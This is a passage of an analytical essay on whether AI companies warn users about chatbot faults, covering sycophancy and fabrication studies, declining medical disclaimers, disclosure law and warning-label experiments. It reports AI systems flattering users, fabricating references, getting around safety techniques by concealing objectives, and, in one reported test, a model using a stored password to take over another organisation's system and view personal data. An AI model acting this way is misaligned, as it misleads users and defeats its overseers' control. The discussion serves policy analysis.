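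Companies could advertise other differences too. *Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication* compared four chatbots' advice on straightening teeth. Its raters found safety concerns in 15% of ChatGPT's answers, 20% of Claude's, 42.5% of Copilot's and 62.5% of Gemini's. Each chatbot gave only 40 answers, so the gap between ChatGPT and Claude is two answers and may be chance, but the gap between ChatGPT and Gemini is far too large to be chance. These results would give OpenAI a reason to bring up bad dental advice and Google a reason to avoid the subject.

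### Users like to be flattered

Some faults are harder to mention because users enjoy them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies, and found that the models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong in every one of these posts, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

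They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Some used a version that the researchers had made about as sycophantic as leading commercial models, and the others used a non-sycophantic one. Those who talked to the sycophantic version felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that participants rated the sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality.

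A company therefore risks losing users if it makes its chatbot less sycophantic, and perhaps also if it tells them about the sycophancy. In one of the other experiments, sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who thought their adviser was objective. A notice saying "this chatbot tends to take your side" would undermine that impression, though it might not make people less keen to return.

These results show what people said they would do after one reading or conversation, and nobody tracked whether they came back. Users can also turn against flattery, as they did with the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Both findings can hold if people like flattery they mistake for honest judgment and dislike flattery they notice. If so, companies have a reason not to warn users about sycophancy, because an effective warning would make users notice the flattery.

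### Rates that are hard to state and attacks that are easy to copy

Companies also have more respectable reasons for saying little. One is that a chatbot has no single failure rate to report. In this respect it is more like a bank than a printer. Gabaix and Laibson note that a printer's running costs come down to the cost of ink per page, while no single figure sums up the fees for a bank's thousands of services.

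Fabrication rates can vary widely even within a narrow subject. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* measured how many references were fabricated in answers about a common skin condition. The rate ranged from 18.2% to 50.0% for ChatGPT and from 10.0% to 58.3% for DeepSeek. Claude gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which left it fewer chances to fabricate any. A company that published a single rate for invented references would mislead many of its users. But it doesn't need an exact rate to warn them that references in medical answers are often fake and that they should look each one up.

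Jailbreaks raise a different problem, because describing one can teach people how to do it. If a company announced that a certain kind of role-play made its chatbot ignore its rules, many people would try it that day. The company might not be able to fix the weakness quickly, since similar tricks may still work after retraining.

This is a good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret, but not to hide the fact that jailbreaks work. Parents need to know that a determined teenager can probably get around a chatbot's rules, but they don't need the exact prompt. Anthropic has published how often prompt injections succeed without publishing the attacks, and a company could do the same for jailbreaks.

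A warning to users can also help people who want to misuse the product. When OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations, vulnerable users and their families could learn when to be careful, but anyone who wanted to break the rules could also learn to keep talking. The benefit to users seems much larger than the help to attackers, who could have discovered the weakness by persisting.

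### The decline of medical disclaimers

If competition discourages warnings, they should become rarer as companies compete for users. The best evidence that this has happened comes from medicine. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek released between 2022 and 2025. They gave each model 500 medical questions that people commonly search for online, covering symptoms, emergencies, drug interactions, mental health and test results, and gave the models that could read images 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and pictures of skin. They submitted every question and image three times and checked the answers for statements that the model wasn't a medical professional or wasn't qualified to give medical advice.

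The share of answers to the medical questions that included such a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 models and 0.97% for 2025 models. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave none. Disclaimers were especially rare on questions about medicines and drug interactions, appearing in 2.5% of answers across all years, though a wrong answer about mixing drugs can be dangerous.

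The size of the fall is uncertain. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and depends heavily on the mix of questions, since that model gave a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers about mental health and 0.3% of its answers about medicines. The reported fall for images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, is doubtful. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four image models from 2025, gave disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type of image, and a simple average of the four models' rates is about 10%.

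Sharma and colleagues also didn't count advice to see a doctor, which chatbots often give. For *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (2026), Reis and colleagues gave 227 real patients' questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3 in July 2025. Of the 908 answers, 97% told the patient to consult a professional, at least if the symptoms got worse. The advice was more urgent when the patient's condition sounded more serious. Grok 3, which gave no disclaimers in the earlier test, plainly told patients to see a doctor in 89% of its answers here. Although the questions were different and these patients all had undiagnosed symptoms, the contrast suggests that chatbots stopped saying "I'm not a doctor" but kept telling people to see one.

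A much larger test supports the same conclusion. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, reported on 35,055 answers from 41 models to questions about mental-health treatment. They wrote each case in three ways, as if a clinician, a relative or the patient were asking. Only 11% of answers included a disclaimer, while 85% advised consulting a professional. A language model did this counting and may have overcounted the advice, since human coders found it in only 74% of a sample where the model found it in 85%. The advice appeared in 95% of answers to patients and relatives and 66% of answers to clinicians.

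"See a doctor" is arguably the more useful sentence because it tells the user what to do, but it doesn't tell her that the rest of the answer may be wrong. If the explanation of her symptoms sounds confident, she may believe it and not see a doctor.

### Competition or better answers?

Companies may have dropped disclaimers to gain users' trust. The MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn suggests this in O'Donnell's MIT Technology Review article, *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, and says of the change, "It's increasing the usage." This is an outsider's reading of the companies' motives, but it fits the change itself. The companies dropped "I'm not a doctor," which makes a chatbot sound less trustworthy, but kept "see a doctor," which makes it sound responsible.

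The innocent explanation is that better answers need fewer disclaimers. Sharma and colleagues found some support for this in the medical images, where models that diagnosed more accurately gave fewer disclaimers (the correlation was −0.64; −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). The correlation was strongest for mammograms and not statistically significant for chest X-rays or skin images. The study didn't report accuracy on the written questions, where disclaimers had almost vanished. Newer models also tend to be more accurate, so anything else that reduced disclaimers over those years would produce a similar correlation.

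Models also seem to have improved too slowly to explain some of the changes. GPT-4o gave disclaimers for 11.7% of mammograms in its May 2024 version, 1.7% in August and none in November. It is unlikely to have improved enough at reading mammograms in six months to make every disclaimer unnecessary. If accuracy were the main reason for the drop, models should also have kept disclaimers on the questions they still answered badly.

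Neither explanation accounts well for the differences between companies. The table shows how often each developer's oldest and newest models in the study by Flathers and colleagues included a disclaimer in their answers to patients.

| Developer | Oldest model tested | Newest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo: 12% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 62% | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 1% |
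| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 2% | Claude Fable 5: 2% |
| xAI | Grok 4.3: 56% | Grok 4.6: 40% |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6: 27% | Kimi K3: 1% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Flash: 24% | DeepSeek V4 Pro: 28% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 8B: 8% | Qwen 3.8 Max: 4% |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3: 2% | Mistral Medium 3.5: 1% |

The disclaimer rate fell sharply at Google and Moonshot, but Flathers and colleagues saw no clear pattern across model families or generations. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus, released between the two Qwen models in the table, gave patients a disclaimer in 91% of its answers. Quality can't explain these differences, because Mistral's small Ministral 3 8B gave patients a disclaimer in 2% of its answers and xAI's far more capable Grok 4.5 did so in 50%. Competition doesn't explain them well either, since all these companies want users and xAI's models still gave disclaimers often.

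The tests also accessed the models through the interface for software developers. A company's app adds its own instructions and an on-screen notice below the answer, so some companies may have moved the disclaimer from the answer to that notice. Users would still be worse off, because the notice can't give a stronger warning when a question is more urgent.

Sharma and colleagues couldn't determine what caused the decline, because companies don't publish the relevant details of how they build their models. Competition and ordinary product improvement possibly caused it together. Companies train models partly on users' ratings, and people who rate confident, agreeable answers more highly will probably give lower ratings to answers that open with "I'm not a doctor". A model trained on those ratings would learn to leave the sentence out, even if nobody at the company decided to remove it.

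## The case for a legal duty to warn, and the case for fixing the product instead

A company could put medical disclaimers back into its chatbot's answers, but it could lose users to rivals whose answers sound more confident. The main argument for a legal duty to warn is that it would remove this disadvantage by applying to every company. The best evidence that law can get an AI company to describe its product's faults comes from rules that protect investors.

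### What Anthropic told investors

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic made public its prospectus, the document a company must publish before first selling shares on the stock market. The "risk factors" section takes up 93 of its 335 pages, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, while SpaceX's takes up 38 of more than 250. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts Anthropic's section at about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's.

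Securities law explains much of the length of Anthropic's 93-page list of risks. A company must describe the main risks to investors, and if it leaves out an important one, they can sue over their losses without proving that it meant to deceive them. Listing an extra risk has almost no downside, so lawyers list everything they can think of. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that sprawling lists are common. But SpaceX and Meta wrote far less under much the same law, and Anthropic has long talked about the dangers of AI more than most companies do, so part of the length is probably Anthropic's own choice.

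Anthropic conceded that its safeguards are incomplete and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). This disclosure covers jailbreaks but gives no figure for how often they succeed.

Anthropic was more forthcoming about unexpected behaviour. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) quotes its warning that its AI may "behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Anthropic disclosed actual incidents too. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks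 as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that four models reached outside computer systems during security tests mistakenly left connected to the internet. One of them used a stored password to take control of another organisation's system and viewed someone's personal data.

Ordinary wrong answers drew much less attention. Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO statement*, quotes a passage about how a "systemic flaw, bias, or error" in today's models could pass into later ones and be hard to detect. Otherwise inaccuracy comes up mainly as a source of lawsuits. Almazora reports that Anthropic told investors harm from its models' outputs could lead to several kinds of legal claim, including failure-to-warn claims, which allege that a product was defective because its maker gave inadequate notice of a foreseeable risk. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends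 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, says the filing mentions overreliance, or trusting the model when it is wrong, only once and in passing.

A Claude user sees a seven-word warning: "Claude can make mistakes. Please double-check responses." It covers wrong answers but not circumvented safeguards or unexpected behavior, which Anthropic described to investors at greater length in its prospectus. The comparison is a little unfair, because much of the prospectus concerns things users don't need to know, such as data centers and a dispute with the Pentagon, and Anthropic tells users more in its help pages and system cards. Still, a small business about to put Claude on its website would benefit from knowing that people have gotten around the safeguards before.

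Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, objects that Anthropic's prospectus covers harms only where they might cost the company money. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about the harms to everyone else. The company would have to state in it who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. He also notes that Anthropic told prospective shareholders that what it says in public about the dangers of AI "may be used against us in litigation". A company with that worry has a reason to tell users less unless the law requires disclosure.

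The prospectus is weaker evidence that a legal duty would produce *useful* warnings. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic played down the danger in the prospectus to sound like a normal company, and he describes such filings as mostly repetitive boilerplate that no one will read. The law got Anthropic to write a great deal, but a similar law might not get it to tell users which answers to check.

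### What 42 attorneys general asked for

In December 2025, attorneys general, the chief legal officers of American states and territories, tried to get warnings to users without new legislation by writing to 13 companies. These included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and makers of companion chatbots such as Replika. Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) lists signatories from 38 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. California, where most of the companies are based, isn't on the list. The letter cited several deaths, including the suicides of a 14-year-old and a 16-year-old.

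The officials demanded safety testing, procedures for recalling a model, and "clear and conspicuous" warnings about harmful outputs. They also wanted companies to separate safety decisions from revenue decisions and to directly notify users exposed to "potentially harmful sycophantic or delusional outputs", according to MediaPost's *AGs To Big Tech*.

Recalls already happen. OpenAI, for example, withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users within days of releasing it. A duty to notify users would also have required OpenAI to write to everyone who had used the update and tell them that the advice they received that week might have been flattery. Such a duty seems workable when a company discovers a fault in a particular version and knows who used it.

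A duty to notify affected users is much less workable for everyday hallucinations. The attorneys general counted any output that is false or likely to mislead as "delusional". If 1% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 had received such an answer in a given week, OpenAI would have owed five million notices for that week. It would also have had to find the false answers, and a company that could reliably find them could usually correct them before the user saw them.

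The attorneys general asked the companies to arrange meetings and commit to changes by January 16, 2026. Their announcement included no plan to publish the answers, so outsiders can't easily tell which of the 13 companies agreed to what. A letter can't force the companies to comply, but the attorneys general who signed it can sue, and some states have since sued chatbot companies.

### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

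The main economic objection to a legal duty to warn is that a company can avoid disclosing risks by not looking for them. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell analysed this problem in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012).

Suppose a company earns $10 million a year from an agent that it has never tested against prompt injection. A test would cost $500,000 and is equally likely to show that the agent is safer or less safe than users assume. The company will earn $12 million if users learn that the agent is safer, and $8 million if they learn that it is less safe.

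| Rule | Earnings after a good result | Earnings after a bad result | Average, minus the cost of the test | Earnings without a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company may stay silent | $12 million | $10 million | $10.5 million | $10 million |
| Company must publish what it knows | $12 million | $8 million | $9.5 million | $10 million |

The company runs the test only if it can hide a bad result. Under the duty to publish, users therefore learn nothing, whereas without it they would at least hear about a good result half the time.

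The table covers only the case where users infer nothing from a company's silence. Making users more suspicious wouldn't solve the problem, because a silent company might never have run the test.

Polinsky and Shavell find that a duty to disclose benefits users once a company has information about its product's risks, but can also lead companies to run fewer tests. The duty does harm only when the loss from those missing tests is greater than the benefit of disclosure. They also find that mandatory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect under strict liability, where a company pays for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. Users who expect full compensation don't mind how risky the product is, so the company loses nothing by telling them. But chatbot makers may not face strict liability, which applies mainly to products. Anthropic told investors that whether AI systems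 are products or services is still an open legal question.

The usual reply is that the law should also require companies to test, which American product law already does to some extent. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and said they had a duty to test their products. The American Law Institute is a body of judges, lawyers and professors whose summaries of the law many courts follow. Its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) similarly treats a seller as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed, so a company gains no legal protection by remaining ignorant.

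Voluntary promises are a poor substitute for a legal duty. Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* list regular evaluations and staged attacks that look for jailbreaks, but only as techniques the company "may employ".

A duty to test would be harder to write for chatbots than for cars. A regulator can specify the speed and angle of a crash test, but people use chatbots for purposes nobody has listed, and a company could choose tests it expects to pass. The choice of test can greatly change the result. The attack rate for Claude Opus 4.5 was about 12 times as high on Anthropic's later, harder test as on its earlier one.

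The economic objection is probably weaker for AI companies than for many others, because they can't improve a model without measuring its faults. They would keep testing for hallucination under almost any rule. They would be most likely to drop tests that could embarrass them without helping them build a better model, such as a count of how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice after three hours of conversation.

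### The argument against mandated disclosure

Even a duty that companies obeyed in full might not help users. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) that mandatory disclosure is very common and rarely works, because so many things have to go right. Lawmakers must choose the right facts, and companies must present them clearly. Users must then notice, read, understand and act on them. If each of these six steps succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, the disclosure would help only about a quarter of the time.

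Ben-Shahar and Schneider identify two problems of quantity. One is overload, where a single disclosure is too long for anyone to absorb. Anthropic's 93 pages would be an example if the readers were ordinary users. The other is accumulation, where a notice that may be short and easy to read by itself competes for attention with notices from banks, doctors, employers and every website a person visits. Lawmakers consider each new disclosure separately, so adding one more always seems like a small burden.

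They also think that lawmakers like disclosure because it appears to cost little and offends few people, and that it can take the place of rules that would do more good. They therefore want lawmakers to largely give up on disclosure rather than try to simplify the forms.

The argument against required disclosures is most convincing for long documents about complicated decisions, such as mortgages. It is weaker against a label on the switch that gives an agent internet access, because the user sees the label while making the one decision it concerns. Disclosures can also work when ordinary users don't read them. For example, journalists read the attack rates in Anthropic's system cards and passed them on to corporate buyers.

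### Fixing the product first

Howard Latin, another law professor, objects to relying on even short, clear warnings. *"Good" Warnings, Bad Products, and Cognitive Limitations* (1994) criticised American courts for assuming that people read warnings and follow them. An earlier edition of the Restatement had allowed sellers to assume this, and had treated a product as free of defects if it was safe for anyone who obeyed its warning. Citing psychological research, Latin argued that careful people also misread instructions, forget them, get distracted and underestimate their own chance of an accident. Manufacturers can predict these lapses, so he argued that a good warning shouldn't excuse a manufacturer that could have removed the danger at reasonable cost.

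The 1998 Restatement adopted much the same principle. A company that can reasonably design a risk out of its product must do so, rather than rely on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place. The Texas Supreme Court applied this rule the same year in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Company v. Martinez*. A mechanic had tried to mount a 16-inch tire on a 16.5-inch rim, despite a label on the tire that warned of death or serious injury and showed a worker thrown into the air by an explosion. The tire exploded and injured him, but he won because competitors were already using a safer design for the tire's inner edge.

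In Anthropic's own tests, its safeguards stop almost all attacks on its browser agent. Suppose a rival sold an agent without such safeguards and only told users to watch for hidden instructions. If courts treated the agent as a product and the safeguards were affordable, the warning wouldn't protect the rival from liability.

Repairs also have a practical advantage over warnings, which leave users to check for errors themselves. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users spent one minute a week double-checking answers, together they would spend more than eight million hours a week, equal to the working hours of about 200,000 full-time employees. A company that prevents an error does the work once for everyone. Some users, such as people in acute distress, can't check answers at all.

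### Faults that nobody can remove yet

AI companies can't always fix the product instead of warning about it. They don't know how to remove some faults, such as prompt injection, and a chatbot that declined every doubtful question to avoid hallucinating might not be worth using. Under the Restatement, a company that has made its design reasonably safe must still warn about the significant risks that remain. People who want better products and people who want better warnings can therefore agree about many cases.

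The two sides disagree about features that a company could hold back. A company can wait to sell an agent until it can protect the agent from hidden instructions. Anthropic told investors that its models' capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures, according to Mills, but companies have some control over that pace. But a programmer who understands the danger may reasonably want the agent now, and withholding it would protect her from a risk she is willing to take. A targeted warning makes the most sense here.

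Outsiders will often struggle to tell whether a fault is beyond repair, since the company knows best what a repair would cost. The most useful evidence is a rival's product, because a company can't easily call a repair impossible when a competitor has already managed it. The form of a warning also affects the company's incentive to fix the fault. OpenAI has promised to remove each "Elevated Risk" label once its safeguards are good enough, which gives it a small reason to improve them. A general notice that a chatbot can make mistakes creates no such incentive, because it will always be true.

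### Where the four views part

Much of the disagreement is about how users behave. The argument that warnings are profitable assumes that users will notice a targeted warning, check the right answers and keep their subscriptions. The argument from competition assumes that enough of them will cancel or switch to a rival that doesn't warn them. Latin, Ben-Shahar and Schneider expect many to miss the warning or forget it, in which case it would neither protect users nor lose the company much business. Researchers can test at least part of this by showing people different labels and recording what they check.

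The case for a legal duty also depends on how courts and regulators treat companies' warnings. Companies have a reason to be specific if an honest warning helps them in court and silence hurts them. But if plaintiffs can use a warning to prove that a company knew about the danger and sold the product anyway, the company's lawyers will probably advise vague wording.

Finally, companies might not need a law if they could hold one another to a common standard. In the earlier example of two equally flawed chatbots, company A lost money because it alone announced the flaw. If both companies agreed to publish the same warning, neither would gain customers from the other's honesty, but each could still gain some by making its own warning a little harder to find. Whether the agreement lasted would depend on whether the other company noticed this and could respond.

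## Whether warnings change what users do

A warning protects a user only if she notices it, understands it, believes it applies to her and acts on it. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) takes this sequence from earlier research on warnings. A man who asks a chatbot whether he can take two medicines together may never look at the line under the chat box. If he reads "can make mistakes", he may take it to mean small slips, or think that mistakes happen to people who ask more unusual questions. Even if he fully believes the warning, he may not call a pharmacist, because it is late and the answer sounds sensible.

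A user who checks an answer may still miss the error. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of 18 studies, distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. Nearly all the studies measured reliance, but only two examined whether people doubted the answer, so when a warning fails in an experiment, it is often unclear which step went wrong.

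Getting users to notice a warning is probably the easiest step in changing what they do. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The conversation raised support for the policy by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label, even though 97.8% of the people who saw the label remembered it. Nearly everyone in the unlabeled group had realised that they were talking to an AI, so the label added little information. A third group saw the same label together with the chatbot's instructions, which were to argue for the policy and conceal that it was trying to persuade, and their support rose by only 6.3 points.

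If disclosures work by giving people information they lack, "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is unlikely to do much, because many users already seem to know this. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports that 81% of 1,000 American chatbot users surveyed in May 2025 said they had received a false or inaccurate answer in the past 30 days.

### The standard notice

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the wording of ChatGPT's own warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. The students read three short cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. They then read an argument for the diagnosis they had rejected, presented as ChatGPT's, and could change their answer. Students who saw the warning beside the argument switched 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who didn't.

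The study's evidence is weaker than its title suggests, because these students hardly trusted ChatGPT to begin with. Psychologists measure trust in an adviser by how far people move from their first answer towards the advice, where 0 means they ignore it and 1 means they adopt it completely. These students scored 0.15, compared with an average of 0.30 in earlier experiments with advisers of all kinds. A warning can't reduce such low trust by much, but it might have more effect on people who accept most of what a chatbot says.

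Kıyak and colleagues also wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, so a student who switched wasn't necessarily making a mistake. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether the notice helps people reject bad advice in particular. It also couldn't rule out a large effect, since the margin of error ranges from less than half the odds of switching to more than double those odds.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, got a more favourable result from a disclaimer, using questions with right answers. They gave 400 people two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to estimate. Participants answered each question, read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. For one group, the advice ended with a reminder to verify the information and adapt it to the problem.

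On the logic questions, people who saw the reminder followed wrong advice that contradicted their first answer 44% of the time, compared with 56% for people who didn't see it. They also followed right advice slightly more often, 71% of the time compared with 66%, so the reminder didn't make them suspicious of all advice. Bo and colleagues measure appropriate reliance by dividing the rate of following right advice by the rate of following wrong advice. A score of 1 means that people can't tell the two apart. The reminder raised the score from 1.17 to 1.62 and was the only one of three interventions to improve it significantly.

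The reminder didn't reliably improve the score for the jars, and it didn't significantly raise the share of correct final answers on either task. The improvement on the logic questions may be luck, since chance alone would produce a difference that large in about one of every 25 comparisons, and Bo and colleagues reported 36.

Even if the effect is real, it may not last. The participants worked out their own answers before seeing the reminder, which was attached to the advice and appeared four times in about ten minutes. Regular ChatGPT users see the same line at every visit and often have no answer of their own to compare with the chatbot's. Bo and colleagues expect people to tune out a fixed disclaimer over time, as happens with browser security warnings, and suggest that it may work best for new or occasional users.

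These results make the standard notice an easy choice for companies. It costs little and may help some newcomers, and neither experiment gives companies much reason to fear losing customers over it, although Bo's participants rated advice with the reminder as somewhat less helpful.

### Labels above a flattering chatbot

A warning might work better if it names the fault. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,610 people by adapting an earlier experiment by Cheng and colleagues. In that experiment, people who discussed a real conflict with a flattering chatbot became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. In the new study, every participant used a flattering chatbot, which treated whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified.

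One group saw no label, and the others each saw one of three banners, which stayed above the conversation throughout. The table shows how much each banner changed people's ratings compared with no label, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings vary).

| Banner | Wish to use the chatbot again | Moral trust in the chatbot | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
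| "This chatbot is AI, not human" | No clear change | No clear change | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| It may agree with you even when you are wrong | −0.15 | −0.18 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| The same, plus harm to relationships and well-being | −0.11 | −0.16 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

The two explicit banners made people trust the chatbot less, see it as less objective, and want to return to it less. But none of the changes in the last two columns is large enough to distinguish from chance. People apparently let the chatbot persuade them even though they knew it might be flattering them.

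All of these effects are small. A change of 0.15 means that if you randomly paired someone who saw the banner with someone who didn't, the person who saw it would be less keen to return about 54% of the time. The experiment also doesn't rule out an effect on people's judgment. Ibrahim and colleagues decided beforehand that 0.15 was the smallest change worth caring about, and their margin of error for people's belief that they were right extends to about 0.20.

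Even so, a company has little to gain from such a banner. Some users would probably trust the chatbot less and perhaps come back less often, while those in the middle of a quarrel would leave about as sure they were right as before. If the banner protects people at all, it may do so mainly by keeping them away from the chatbot, which is the kind of protection a company would least want to offer.

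The banner "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable benefit or drawback. It is close to the disclosure required by Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which since August 2026 has made companies inform people when they are dealing with an AI. A company could comply with that rule by showing this banner without making its users any less susceptible to flattery.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several reasons why the explicit banners failed. People felt just as understood and cared for with the banner as without it, and flattery may work through those feelings rather than by making the chatbot seem objective. People also tend to think biases affect others more than themselves. The banner also applied to the whole conversation, so users couldn't tell which replies were flattery and which were fair.

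In 2025, Spearing and colleagues published an experiment on false claims written by AI. According to Blanchard and colleagues, its warning about AI as a source made people more skeptical of AI in general but didn't significantly reduce the influence of the particular false claims they read.

The chatbot that argued for a policy is an exception, since disclosing its instructions halved its influence. That disclosure was much more specific than a banner about flattery, and people may find it easier to discount an argument about a policy than praise for their own conduct. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people who read the instructions also thought the methods of the campaign behind the chatbot were less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against the campaign. A chatbot maker usually isn't trying to deceive anyone, but it could reasonably fear that a disclosure strong enough to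 work would also make users think worse of the company.

### Checking in the right place

The paralegal in the earlier example had time to check every answer of the risky kind. A targeted warning can also help someone who doesn't have that much time. Imagine a user who gets 1,000 answers from a chatbot in a year. Fifty are wrong, and she has time to check 100. If she picks the 100 at random, she will catch about five errors. If she knows that 40 of the 50 errors are among the 200 answers that contain a quotation, and checks 100 of those, she will catch about 20. She would have to check 400 answers at random to catch that many.

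She loses little by ignoring the other 800 answers, because they contain only ten errors and random checking would have found about one of them.

The calculation depends on her recognising the risky kind of answer and spotting the error when she checks it. The second is more doubtful.

The closest test of such warnings used simpler systems than chatbots. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) asked 225 people to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones, classify satellite photographs, or identify birds. One group worked alone, a second saw an AI's suggestion for each of 30 items, and a third saw the suggestions plus a warning on the ten items of a kind the AI often got wrong. One warning was about two woodpecker species that the AI confused 80% of the time.

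On the reviews and the birds, people who saw the warnings did better than people who worked alone. They didn't do better on the satellite photographs, where people working alone were already right about 90% of the time. But they weren't significantly more accurate overall on any task than people who saw the AI's suggestions without warnings, which is the comparison that matters most for a company deciding whether to add warnings.

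The warnings clearly helped people correct the AI in only one of the six groups of flagged items, the woodpeckers. Without a warning, many people accepted the AI's wrong answer, although people working alone could tell the two species apart. But people working alone judged only 56% of the reviews correctly, so someone warned that the AI was probably wrong about a review still had no good way to find the right answer. A targeted warning is most useful when the user can act on it, for example by looking up a court case or a drug dose.

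Blanchard and colleagues write that the descriptions "improved error verification and appropriate reliance across three domains", which overstates the results. Their overall judgment is more cautious: general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the methods they reviewed, and targeted warnings look promising but lack evidence. None of the 18 studies tested whether people treat answers on a risky subject differently from answers on a safe one, although the argument for targeted warnings depends on their doing so.

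In Cabrera's study, people who saw the warnings trusted the AI about as much as people who didn't, found it about as helpful and were about as willing to use it again. This is weak evidence that users don't punish a company for a specific and useful warning. Each group had only about 25 people, far too few to detect a drop as small as the one that Ibrahim and colleagues found.

### Links to sources

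A chatbot can also make checking easier by linking to its sources. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). They gave 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional chatbot answered every question and was wrong half the time. When it gave only a short answer, people agreed with 78.2% of its wrong answers. Adding three links reduced this to 68.2% and raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4%.

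When Theta's answers came with links, people rejected more wrong answers and accepted more right ones, which is the effect a good warning should have. They also rated the answers as better justified, which is good for the company. But when Theta added a paragraph of explanation, people agreed with it more often whether it was right or wrong.

However, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. Those who opened one when Theta was wrong gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who saw the links but didn't open any. The questions were deliberately hard, so other checks may succeed more often. But if the user with 1,000 answers recognised only 37% of the errors she checked, she would catch about seven instead of 20, or about two instead of five if she checked at random.

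The links in that experiment were real and relevant. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) tested what happens when they aren't, by showing 4,927 Americans answers taken from Google's AI search summaries. Links made people trust the answers more, and broken or invented links raised trust as much as valid ones. Users' trust therefore gives a company a commercial reason to add links, but little reason to make sure they support the answer.

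### Marks of confidence

Companies could go further and mark each answer, or each part of it, with the model's confidence. So far, users have used such marks poorly.

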